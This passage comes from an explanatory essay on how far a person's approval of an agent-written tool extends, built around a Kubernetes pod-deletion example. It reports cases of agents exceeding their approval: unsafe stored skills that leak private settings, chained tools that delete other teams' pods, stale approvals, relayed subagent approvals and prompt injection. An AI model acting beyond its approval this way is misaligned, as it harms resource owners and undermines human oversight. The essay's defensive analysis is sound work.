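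These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, tested on cases the researchers designed to expose security flaws, and the rates alone can't show how often the agents would have failed without a stored tool. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison with written skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Their agents worked through 25 series of 21 tasks each, nine malicious and the rest harmless, and turned their experience into skills along the way. Before the last three tasks, all harmless, the researchers erased everything except the skill library.

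Mao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for a script that sends a project's private settings to a team server, then has the agent save it as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks only for the usual scripts on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved procedure and sends out the private settings, though this person never asked it to.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method stored unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations later caused harm in the final tasks. The worst caused harm in 30.7% of the final tasks, whereas agents without stored skills caused almost no harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The lower figure is the better guide to Ana's risk because her agent faces no attacker in the running example.

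A person reviewing these skills might not have noticed the problem. When a language model rated how legitimate each unsafe step would look to a reviewer, from 1 to 5, the skills from one learning method averaged about 4.

Shao and colleagues suggested checking a tool before it is stored and again when it is reused, but did not test the idea. Mao and colleagues tested a version of it on OpenClaw. One part of their system removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill. Another tracks what happens when the agent reuses the skill, and retires the skill if it causes harm. Together they cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also reduced completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler variant kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

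Nearly a fifth of the skills written under the full system were still unsafe, so the check at storage missed many. Without the retirement step, agents retrieved unsafe skills twice as often, though harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%. This supports some monitoring after approval, but most of the improvement remained without that step.

### Chains of approved tools

Approving tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Suppose Ana has approved a second tool, `label_pods`, which adds a label to every pod in a namespace and looks harmless because it deletes nothing. Her agent uses it to put `tier=backend` on the pods in another project's namespace, then calls `clear_failed_pods` with that selector. Together, the two tools delete every failing pod in a namespace that Ana never considered, even though both digests match the versions she approved.

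Written skills can form chains as well. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that a harmless-looking skill can tell an agent to download a second one that is openly malicious. A review of the first skill would find only an instruction to install something. In nine of Mao and colleagues' 25 series, the danger came from a sequence that collected data, processed it and sent it elsewhere. The later harmless tasks in those series needed only part of that sequence.

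Nobody could review every combination in advance. KubeIntellect's trial produced 63 tools, which gives 3,906 ways to run one tool and then a different one, before counting longer chains or different inputs. Most of these would be harmless, and software could skip pairs in which neither tool changes anything. For the rest, the software would need to check what the next call is about to do. In Ana's case, it would look up which pods now carry the label before deleting any.

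## What if the cluster has changed since the approval?

When Ana's agent calls `clear_failed_pods` on Thursday, the code, the selector and the caller are the same as on Monday, so a digest of the code would still match. But the selector now matches sixty failing pods, and fifteen are one-off jobs that nothing will recreate. Suppose one of these was converting a database when it crashed. Deleting the pod would also delete its log, which is the only record of where the conversion stopped.

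This can happen without anyone making a mistake. On Monday, the software recorded Ana's approval of the tool and the selector, but not which four pods the selector matched. The tool looks up the label again at every call, so on Thursday it also finds the pods the other project has labelled since.

Defaults can also change what a command does. Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions* lists settings that a delete request may leave out, such as the grace period, which is the time a program gets to shut down. If the request doesn't specify it, Kubernetes uses a value attached to the object, so the same command can give one pod a minute to save its work and another no time. An agent can avoid this by specifying every setting.

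Even a command that names a single pod can act on the wrong one. Within a namespace, Kubernetes identifies an object by its type and name. If somebody deletes a pod called `database-0` and creates another with the same name, a command written for the old pod will act on the new one. Some controllers routinely reuse names this way. Each object also has a UID, which Kubernetes never reuses.

### Time of check to time of use

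Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition and later acts as if it still holds, but the condition has changed in between.

The term comes from operating-system security. In a typical case, a Unix program with administrator rights saves files for ordinary users. It checks that the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between these two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program now overwrites a file the user had no right to change. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, traces the problem to Bishop and Dilger's 1996 work on such races in file access, and also cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a system should check authority at every protected access.

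Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each, an agent did something that the approval did not cover. In 12 of them, the product ran something other than what the user had approved, such as a command with arguments that the approval prompt left out, even though nothing had changed after the approval.

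In the other five, an approval survived a change. One was Cursor's failure to notice an edited configuration entry. The other four were in OpenClaw:

- A user approved running a script, and somebody then rewrote the script.
- A user approved a command, and a changed search path led to a different program.
- A user approved a folder, and the link to it later pointed elsewhere.
- An approved action was waiting in a queue and still ran after the policy had become stricter.

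The vendors classed four of the five as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. Advisories can't show how common such failures are, but Santos-Grueiro found that two current frameworks for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside system.

### Approving the effect

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (Zhang, 2026), from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this problem "stale consent". Agents usually ask people to approve a tool, a session or a set of arguments, and all of these can stay the same while the effect changes. Zhang proposes EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles risky actions in three steps.

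1. **Dry run.** EffectGuard works out what the action would change, without changing anything.
2. **Approval.** A person approves that effect.
3. **Recheck.** Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effect again. The action goes ahead only if the new effect lies within the approved one.

For deletions, the third step compares the pods that the tool would delete now with the pods whose deletion Ana approved. The tool may run if she approved the deletion of every pod on the current list. If one of four approved pods recovers before the deletion, the tool may still delete the other three, but it must stop if the list includes even one new pod.

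Zhang tested this in four simulated domains, using actions that language models proposed. Approval by tool, session or argument let through an unsafe effect that had grown beyond the approved one in about 107 of 1,377 valid proposals (7.8%). EffectGuard let none through. The problem was much more common with tools that accept a reference to look up later, such as a selector, than with tools that require a specific object.

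Another option is to resolve the arguments before asking for approval, so that Ana approves four pod names instead of `tier=backend`. Zhang could apply this in only 49.0% of cases. It worked well in those cases, but it still let through unsafe effects when the software filled in a default later or when a name came to refer to something else, as `database-0` might.

Zhang also tried snapshot locking, which ties an approval to a recorded state of the system. It prevented every unsafe effect but blocked some harmless actions whose effects had not grown. EffectGuard blocked none of these.

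The 7.8% depends on how often the simulated domains changed after an approval, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. EffectGuard's perfect score is also partly due to the simulation. A dry run can report every consequence when the researcher has defined them all, but the consequences on a real cluster are harder to list.

### Dry runs and preconditions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes already has most of what Ana's tool would need for such a check. A delete request can carry a dry-run option, which makes Kubernetes process the request without saving any change. It can also carry preconditions. If these don't hold, Kubernetes refuses the deletion with a "409 Conflict" error. Kubernetes' *Preconditions* lists only two: the object's UID and its resource version, which changes whenever Kubernetes stores a new version of the object.

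With these, the tool could work as follows:

1. List the failing pods that match the selector, record their names and UIDs, and look up whether each has a controller.
2. Send a dry-run deletion for each pod, with the grace period and other settings written out.
3. Show Ana the resulting list, including the fifteen pods that nothing will recreate.
4. After she approves, list the matching pods again and stop if the list contains a pod she has not approved.
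5. Delete the pods one at a time by name, with each approved UID as a precondition.

The last step is necessary because a pod could be replaced just after the check in the fourth step. If the delete request includes the pod's UID, Kubernetes compares it with the current pod's UID as part of the deletion, so it won't delete a new pod that has the old pod's name.

The UID doesn't show whether a pod is still failing. A pod could recover after the second listing, and the tool would delete it anyway. Requiring the approved resource version would prevent this, but the version also changes every time a crashing pod restarts, so the tool would keep hitting conflicts on the pods it is supposed to clear. As a compromise, the tool can read each pod just before deleting it, confirm that it is still failing, and require the resource version from that reading. If a conflict occurs, the tool reads the pod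 again.

Even then, the dry run won't show Ana that a pod holds the only copy of its log, because Kubernetes doesn't record whether somebody has copied the log elsewhere or still needs it. The tool's author would have to anticipate this and add a separate lookup.

Some systems check for unforeseen effects after an action has run but before its results become final. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an approved database update that also leaves behind a notification nobody approved. Before committing a run's lasting changes, their system, EffectMatch, compares them with what the application approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and no correct ones.

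*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents. The software runs the command first, and then a language model reviews a report of its effects. If the model approves, the software keeps the resulting state. The command doesn't run again after approval, so its effects can't differ from the ones approved.

Both approaches need somewhere to hold the changes until they are approved or refused. A database or a folder of code can hold them, but Ana's cluster can't. Deleting a pod stops its program and removes its log, and refusing the deletion afterwards would not bring either back.

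### Harmless changes and needless blocks

A strict check can also block a lot of useful work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026, revised September) measures how much. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to publish it. If an audit update then changes the snapshot's record, the record gets a new version number, but the snapshot is still fit to publish. A failed validation also produces a new version number, so a check that only compares versions would block publication in both cases.

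Zheng and colleagues built sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and introduced a harmful or harmless change just before each one took effect. They used scripted requests to compare three kinds of check on a real database.

| Check | When it blocks the action | Harmless changes that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
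| Version | The record that the agent read has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

All three checks stopped every harmful change that the stated conditions covered. Without a check, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe. The researchers decided how many harmless changes touched the record, and the 80% depends on that choice, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figure.

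A version check needlessly blocks more attempts as the share of harmless changes rises. In a timed test, sixteen other programs were making changes and each agent waited 0.3 seconds before acting. The version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, the agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate check and 33.5% with the version check.

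A predicate check has a different weakness, because somebody has to write down the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not mention, and the predicate check missed all five. The two cruder checks each caught three. All three checks missed a case in which another program began to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The database recorded this in a separate table, so the file's own record did not change. Ana's tool has the same problem with logs, because nothing on a crashed pod changes when a colleague starts relying on its log.

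The researchers added the missing condition, but this only partly fixed the file case. The new check detected uses the database had already recorded but missed one being recorded at the same moment. To catch that too, both programs had to take turns using a shared lock. Ana's tool has no such lock with a colleague who is reading a log.

Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases when the version check relied on a number that the model had copied into its request, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number. None got through when the software kept the number itself. Ana's software should therefore store the approved list of pods and not rely on the agent to repeat it.

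The wording of a refusal also affected whether agents tried the unsafe action again. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and got a possibly outdated reading of the record, retried in 48.2% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents that learned which condition had failed and its current value. These were small open models, so stronger ones may do better, but a bare "409 Conflict" gives an agent about as little information as the first kind of refusal.

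### What has to stay the same?

Shu's system, BSC-R, also checks when an action takes effect. It issues a single-use permit tied to the exact action and to the facts that justified it, such as who authorised it and under which policy. In a test of 10,302 cases, BSC-R let through all 5,899 valid actions and none of the 4,403 that had become invalid. A version that compared only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones. An identical command is therefore poor evidence that an approval still holds, at least in a test where circumstances often change.

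BSC-R let through 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks that other researchers designed. The failures mostly involved facts that its permits did not include, which is the same weakness as an incomplete predicate.

An earlier version of BSC-R refused valid actions because it required the authorisation record to keep the same internal identifier, and another program sometimes recreated an equivalent record under a new one. Checking pod UIDs could cause the same problem. If a pod's UID changes seconds after Ana approves its deletion, the tool should stop. But over several weeks, controllers will replace many pods with equivalent ones, so a new UID after that long is no cause for concern.

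"Effect binding" can mean something narrower than what EffectGuard does. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, published in October, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) want the action that runs to be exactly the one the user approved. Their system, ASU, puts each tool call into a standard form and shows it to the user, whose phone signs a digest of it. ASU then runs the stored call, so the agent can't change the arguments after the approval. This protection matters because four of the eight approval mechanisms in agent frameworks for which Kodathala and colleagues could measure this allowed somebody to change what ran after a person had approved it.

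But the digest covers the call and its arguments. ASU resolves some references, such as links between files, before it asks for approval, but Kodathala and colleagues describe no step that looks up which pods a selector matches. If another project started using the label `tier=backend` between Ana's approval and the run, the digest would apparently still match. ASU protects Ana against an agent that changes the command, and EffectGuard also protects her against changes in the system the command acts on.

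An approval can also end while the cluster stays the same. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the approval. The files and their destination haven't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes out. The final check must therefore cover the approval as well as the cluster.

The software that checks approvals must also keep each approval together with the facts it was based on. Suppose Ana approves deleting four pods, later approves deleting ten, and then withdraws the second approval. If the software looks up a valid approval and an up-to-date list of pods separately, it could combine the first approval with the second list and delete ten pods, although the only approval still in force covers four.

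### From seconds to weeks

All these studies concern the delay between an approval and a single execution. In Zheng and colleagues' timed tests, that delay was 0.05 or 0.3 seconds. ASU lets a user approve similar later calls, but only within one session and up to a set number of uses. None of the studies tested a tool that a person approves on Monday and an agent reuses for weeks, so applying their results to Ana's case is an inference.

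A selector can match different pods after three seconds or three weeks, so the problem has the same cause over either period, but the remedies are harder to transfer. Suppose that on Tuesday four backend pods are crashing, all with controllers, just as on Monday. If the software applied EffectGuard's rule to Monday's approval, it would block the run, because the controller has replaced Monday's pods and none of the new ones is on the approved list. It would block the run on every later day too. Taken literally, approving the effect means asking before every use, although with a better prompt than most agents show.

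The other checks would give different results if the software applied them to Monday's approval:

| What the software checks | Tuesday: four new pods, all with controllers | Thursday: sixty pods, fifteen without controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The call is the same | Deletes all four | Deletes all sixty |
| The pods' resource versions are the same | Stops | Stops |
| Every pod is on Monday's list | Stops | Stops |
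| Each pod is failing and has a controller | Deletes all four | Deletes 45 and leaves 15 |

Only the last check distinguishes the two days. Any change to the pods over a few seconds may be a warning sign, but the pods are bound to change over several weeks, so checking for change would bring back the daily prompts. A check on conditions can allow Tuesday's harmless run and protect the fifteen one-off jobs on Thursday.

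It would still delete 45 pods, many of them belonging to another project, because each pod meets the conditions on its own. Ana would also need to limit how many pods it can delete in total or whose pods it can delete.

Whether her approval still applies depends on how she would describe what she approved. It covers Thursday's run if she approved deleting whatever fails under `tier=backend`, but it covers no later run if she approved deleting four particular pods. She probably meant something in between, such as restarting a few crashed test pods, but the software recorded only the code, the selector and her approval.

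## Does one person's approval cover other users?

When Ben's agent finds `clear_failed_pods` in the shared library and runs it on the test cluster, only the person is new, so neither a digest nor a check on the pods gives any reason to stop. Whether Ana's approval covers him depends on three things:

- whether Ana had the authority to approve the tool for Ben's team
- whether Ben may delete these pods himself
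- whether the people who own the pods ever agreed

These do not always go together. Ana might be in charge of tools for the whole company while Ben still has no right to delete another team's pods. Software can easily skip all three, as when KubeIntellect's registry makes a new tool available to every other agent at once.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could update the statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating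 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler had permissions from two parties and no way to indicate whose it was using for a particular file, which is why Hardy calls it a confused deputy.

According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong when the staff gave it the extra permission. Ana's tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it ran under her own login on Monday, and somebody later puts it in the shared library and gives it a service account that can delete pods for every team on the test cluster. The digest hasn't changed, but Ben can now use the tool to delete pods that he couldn't delete by hand. He could do this by accident, because an ordinary selector such as `tier=backend`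 may match another team's pods.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by checking for its name, but someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. That would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

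Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't direct the compiler to the billing file without having a capability for that file too. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy, but his diagnosis holds even if one rejects the remedy.

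### Who can delete what

Suppose the test cluster has four namespaces: `web` for Ana's team, `search` for Ben's, `data` for a third team and `kube-system` for the cluster's own services. Ana looks after the cluster and may delete pods in the three teams' namespaces. Ben may delete pods only in `search`, and Carla, an administrator, may delete them anywhere. The table shows where each person could delete pods through the tool.

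| Caller | The tool uses its own service account | The tool uses all the caller's rights | The tool uses the caller's rights, but only in team namespaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | `web`, `search`, `data` | `web`, `search`, `data` | `web`, `search`, `data` |
| Ben | `web`, `search`, `data` | `search` | `search` |
| Carla | `web`, `search`, `data` | All four | `web`, `search`, `data` |

If the tool runs under its own service account, it is a confused deputy whenever Ben calls it. If it runs with the caller's rights, Ben can do nothing through it that he couldn't do by hand. But this is riskier for Carla, because with her rights a mistake in Ana's code could take down the cluster's own services. Hardy also mentions this danger, noting that anyone who runs a program lends it their authority, which a Trojan horse (a harmful program in disguise) exploits.

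If the tool has its own account, the three teams must trust everyone who can call it. If it instead runs with the caller's rights, each caller must trust the code, and Ana's review helps Carla only if Carla has reason to rely on it.

Kubernetes supports the arrangement in the last column through a feature called impersonation. The agent's service account sends a request that names Ben. Kubernetes checks that the account may act for him, then evaluates the request as if he had sent it. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that under the original permission, an agent that could act as Ben could do everything Ben could do, in every namespace. A newer version, constrained impersonation, is still in beta but has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.36. It requires one permission to act as Ben and another to perform a particular action in a particular place on behalf of users.

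Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), the proposal for this feature, gives the example of a program that works "as a deputy" and starts or stops virtual machines for its users. The user must have the right to perform the action, but the deputy doesn't need it. Ana's tool could therefore work for all three callers even if its own service account had no right to delete pods. The tool could still use that account for other work, such as writing to a shared log, much as Tymshare's compiler could choose between two authorities.

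An administrator can accidentally undo this protection by leaving the older permission on the agent's account, because Kubernetes falls back on it whenever the stricter check fails. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can also run them as any service account there. If the agent's account were in `search` and had its own delete rights, Ben could start a pod with those rights and bypass the tool and its approvals. The software should also take Ben's name from his login rather than from the language model, because a confused or manipulated agent could enter Ana's name instead.

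OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a similar choice for office agents that colleagues can share. For each connected app, the builder chooses whether every user signs in with their own account or the agent uses one shared connection. OpenAI warns that if the builder connects a personal account, other people may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator." It recommends using a service account for shared connections. This keeps the builder's private files out of reach, but users can still act with rights that aren't their own.

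Whether users share the same access sometimes depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in the messaging service Slack generally use shared connections, because Slack can't pause a run to have each user sign in. If Ana's team put the clean-up tool in a Slack channel with a shared connection, everyone in the channel would call it with the same rights.

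Researchers have paid little attention to agents with several users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users set an agent's permissions, and found only one that considers a malicious user among several. They note that a customer service agent must not let customers decide what they themselves may do. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

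### Consent for one user and for everyone

Ana looks after the test cluster, so she may well have had the authority to approve the tool for everyone on it. But nobody asked her to. Her prompt was about clearing some pods and keeping a tool, and she answered as a user who wanted her test run to finish.

Microsoft Entra ID, which manages logins and app permissions for organisations, separates these two kinds of decision. When an employee first signs in to an app, Entra shows the permissions it requests. If the employee is allowed to accept them and does, the app can act as that employee, and Entra usually doesn't ask that person again. Microsoft calls this acceptance user consent. A colleague who signs in to the same app gets a separate prompt.

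With admin consent, an administrator accepts an app's permissions for the whole organisation, and employees see no prompt unless the app later requests more. Microsoft treats this as a sensitive decision and tells administrators to refuse if they aren't confident they know who controls the app and why it requests the permissions. An administrator can also consent for a single employee, or approve the app for the organisation but let only certain people use it.

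Whether a permission needs an administrator's approval depends on how much data it exposes. By default, Microsoft lets employees give an app access to their own mailbox but not unrestricted access to all the organisation's files. These defaults can change. Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025) reports that, after a change in July 2025, organisations that had kept the default settings would need an administrator to approve four more permissions, including one for reading files. If their organisation has turned the option on, employees who can't consent can send a request with a written justification and get the decision by email.

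An app with admin consent can still act as whichever employee has signed in, so an administrator can spare everyone the consent prompt without letting Ben's copy of the app open Ana's mail. An administrator can also let an app use data directly, with no user signed in, which is closer to a tool with its own service account. The company would likewise have to decide who approves Ana's tool for Ben's team and whose rights the tool uses when Ben calls it.

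### Shared skills

Agent products have begun to make similar distinctions for skills, including those the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes several ways a skill can reach a colleague. Suppose Ana is an ordinary member of her organisation, not an owner, and her agent has packaged the clean-up tool as a skill.

| How the skill reaches Ben | Who agrees to it | What happens when Ana changes it |
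|---|---|---|
| Ana shares it with him directly | Ben turns it on | Ben gets the new version at the next use |
| Ana publishes it, and the organisation requires review | An owner or appointed reviewer approves it | Ben keeps the old version until a reviewer approves the new one |
| Ana publishes it, and publishing is open | Ben installs it | Ana can publish the new version without review |

If Ana shares the skill directly, Ben's one decision to turn it on covers every edit she or her agent makes afterwards, and the edited tool would reach him without a prompt. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* advises people to read even a colleague's skill before they turn it on, but reading Monday's version wouldn't protect Ben from an edit made on Friday.

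The review route is much closer to admin consent. The reviewer sees every file in a fixed version and what has changed since the last one, then decides whether everyone gets the skill or only certain groups. Review isn't always the default, however. On Anthropic's Team plans, publishing is generally open by default. On Enterprise plans that haven't chosen a setting, publishing is open if automatic security scanning is on and requires review if it is off.

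Owners' own submissions skip the review, although Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends that authors never review their own skills. The guide also warns developers who use skills through Anthropic's API to specify a version. If they don't, a new version from anyone in the workspace immediately changes what their production agents run.

In ChatGPT, administrators decide which roles may share a skill, publish it to the whole workspace, or install it for other members. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* explains that a skill installed for other people is used automatically. If Ana's role let her install skills for others, she could add her skill to Ben's account, and his agent could call it before he knew it existed.

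### Approvals passed on by another agent

Ben's agent may also hand the job to a second agent, called a subagent. Suppose Ben writes that the search tests are stuck, and his agent starts a subagent with the instruction "Delete the failing backend pods. The tool is approved." The subagent receives this where a user's request normally goes. As Anthropic explains in its March 2026 article on auto mode, tasks inside a subagent therefore "look fully authorized", but Ben never asked for a deletion.

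Auto mode checks a task before a subagent receives it, when the software can still compare the task with what the user wrote, and can block the handoff. It checks again when the subagent finishes, because a prompt injection may have redirected the subagent. If the second check finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the results but still returns them.

The model that makes these checks receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The model doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, so if Ben's agent looked up Ana's approval in the skill library, the model would presumably never receive that record. It would check the deletion against what Ben had asked for. Anthropic gives an example of an action that auto mode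 blocks, in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the cluster job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

Anthropic publishes error rates for auto mode as a whole but not for the handoff checks, so it is unclear how many unauthorised tasks they stop. Ignoring relayed approvals also means ignoring some genuine ones. If Ana has the authority to approve tools for Ben's team, his software could confirm this from a record that agents can't edit, listing who approved the tool, which version and for which users. The phone signature in Kodathala and colleagues' system would prove that Ana approved a particular call, but not that she had the authority to approve it for Ben.

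### The owners of the pods

If all four pods belong to Ben's team and he has the right to delete them, people outside the team don't have much reason to object. But suppose Ana runs the tool and one of the pods belongs to the `data` team. She has the right to delete it under every arrangement in the table, even though the `data` team may never have heard of the tool.

Approval systems often don't require consent from everyone affected. When Ben lets an app read his mailbox, the app can also read what Ana wrote to him, and Entra doesn't require her consent. Asking the `data` team before every run would create more prompts and send them to people who know even less about why the tool is running.

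The team can use Kubernetes permissions to agree in advance. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. A tool with its own service account therefore can't delete pods in `data` until somebody grants it that right. If each team controls the grants in its own namespace, the `data` team can decide for itself. But if an administrator grants the right across the whole cluster, the team can't opt out, because it can't write an exception.

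Granting the right to the tool's account isn't quite enough, because the `data` team may be willing to let Ana, but not Ben, clean up its pods. With constrained impersonation, the team could grant Ana the right to delete pods in `data` and let the tool use that right on her behalf. If Ben called the same tool, his request to delete those pods would be refused.

However, namespaces are a crude way to mark ownership. In the sixty-pod case, the other project's pods might be in the same namespace as Ana's. An ordinary grant to delete pods there would cover both projects, so Kubernetes would allow the deletion. The tool would need to check who owns each pod, for instance from a label that only the owner can change.

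### Would one good reviewer be better?

Asking each user to approve a shared tool may protect them less than it seems to. Like users who face too many prompts, Ben might approve the tool without opening the file. Even if he read it, he might not know enough about Kubernetes to spot a missing check for controllers. Researchers in Liu and colleagues' study needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that rate, forty users would spend 10 to 20 hours on the same code. If a specialist spent an afternoon studying it instead, the company would still save time.

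In its enterprise guide, Anthropic asks reviewers to read every file, run the scripts in an isolated environment and list every command that the skill tells the agent to run. Few users would attempt this, so the case for a central reviewer is strong, but the evidence is indirect. Studies of prompts show that individuals often review badly, but they don't show that an appointed reviewer does much better. Appointed reviewers may also tire.

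A single reviewer's mistake also affects every user. If forty users each had a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about 87%. A single reviewer would have to be very good to match that. This advantage disappears if none of the users read the file, or if whoever notices the flaw declines the tool without telling anyone. A company could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having a specialist approve each version and letting any user suspend it for everyone.

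The owners of the pods have no say under either arrangement. None of the eight steps in Anthropic's checklist involves checking whose resources a skill might delete.

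## What does a single yes cover in principle?

Ana approved `clear_failed_pods` to get a test moving, but in the production run an agent uses it to silence an alert. The code hasn't changed since she read it, and the caller may well have the right to delete those pods. Whether her approval extends to this run depends on what a yes covers, which philosophers have studied mostly in terms of consent.

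### Consent and authorisation

Consent is usually understood as waiving a right of one's own. If Ana lends Ben her car, she temporarily gives up her right to have him leave it alone. Philosophers dispute the details, and Hallie Liberto, for instance, argues in *Green Light Ethics* that giving permission works quite differently from transferring property. But the choice belongs to the person whose right it is. As *Permissive consent* points out, she may consent on a whim, for selfish reasons or against her own interests. That paper considers only permission given by individuals, not by institutions.

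Ana's approval is institutional, so "authorisation" describes it better than "consent". The pods belong to her employer, her colleagues may need the logs, and customers depend on the service. When she clicks yes, she uses authority that her employer gave her, and she is accountable for how she uses it.

Ana can't authorise more than she is in charge of. She looks after the test cluster, so the production run may lack authorisation even if she wanted it and said so. Someone who carelessly lends out her car bears most of the loss herself, which makes it fairer to hold her to her words, but when Ana approves something carelessly, much of the loss falls on people who never agreed to anything. Her approval may help to decide who is to blame, but it doesn't make the run acceptable to those people.

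Even so, much of the work on consent carries over, because both kinds of permission have limits, and someone other than the person who gave permission has to work out what it covers. The limits can concern the person, the action, the time or the purpose. *Permissive consent* gives the example of a train passenger who lets a stranger take the seat beside her. She hasn't let anyone else take it, or let the stranger borrow her newspaper.

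### Three accounts of scope

*The Scope of Consent*, by the philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021), defines the scope of consent as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting, and compares three accounts of what determines it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the accounts with a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer home while she is away, and asks whether the friend may bring a dog.

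On the intention account, the owner's yes covers the dog if she intended to permit it. On the communication account, the friend must also have understood that she intended this. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a requirement of this kind, that both sides share an understanding of what the consent changes between them.

Dougherty defends the evidence account. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the exact principle, which has three conditions. Applied to the dog, they are:

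1. The owner has consented and has not withdrawn her consent.
2. The available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to bringing the dog.
3. The evidence the friend would have after making the checks she ought to make also supports it.

The evidence can include customs about guests, earlier visits and what the friend knows about the owner. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

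Dougherty's main objection to the intention account concerns mistakes. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" and pictures a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. She intended to permit only the retriever, yet most people would say the Labrador may come too. In a similar case from *Permissive consent*, an employee tells her boss to take her motorcycle for a ride only because she believes it won't start. It starts, and the boss rides it. The intention account implies that the boss rode it without consent, which is hard to accept when the employee freely offered it.

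Defenders of the intention account can reply that whether the boss wronged the employee is a separate question from whether the boss deserves blame. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude and can exist without anyone communicating it. On this view, someone who reasonably relies on a misleading yes may be blameless even though there was no consent.

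The dispute over the communication account concerns messages that never arrive. If a car owner leaves a note saying a friend may borrow the car, the account implies that the friend has no permission until he reads it. Dougherty finds this counterintuitive. Bromwich (2023), in *The Scope of Consent*, a review of Dougherty's book, considers it a possible strength. If the note falls behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to believe he may take the car, so he couldn't justify taking it.

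On the facts described, all three accounts agree that Ana's approval did not cover the production run. She was thinking about a test, she told the agent nothing about production, and a request to unblock a test is poor evidence that she meant anything broader. The accounts would disagree if the facts about Monday were different.

| What happened on Monday | Intention: is production covered? | Communication: is production covered? | Evidence: is production covered? |
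|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and the prompt mentioned only the test | No | No | No |
| Ana also meant to allow production but told nobody | Yes | No | No |
| She wrote this in a note that the agent can find but hasn't read | Yes | No | Yes |
| The prompt said "for use on any cluster", but Ana skimmed it and thought only of the test | No | No | Probably, unless the agent ought to have checked with her |

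The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice, given how people read prompts. On the evidence account, the public meaning of an exchange outweighs what one side privately had in mind, which counts against Ana. But the evidence also includes whatever the agent would have learned from the checks it ought to make. Deleting pods on a cluster that serves customers seems serious enough that the agent should ask first, and Ana would have replied that she meant only the test cluster.

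Her click is also weaker evidence of intent than a spoken invitation, because people often approve prompts without much thought and may not intend everything in them. If approvals depend on such evidence, this habit affects what they cover as well as how well they protect anyone.

### Objections to the evidence account

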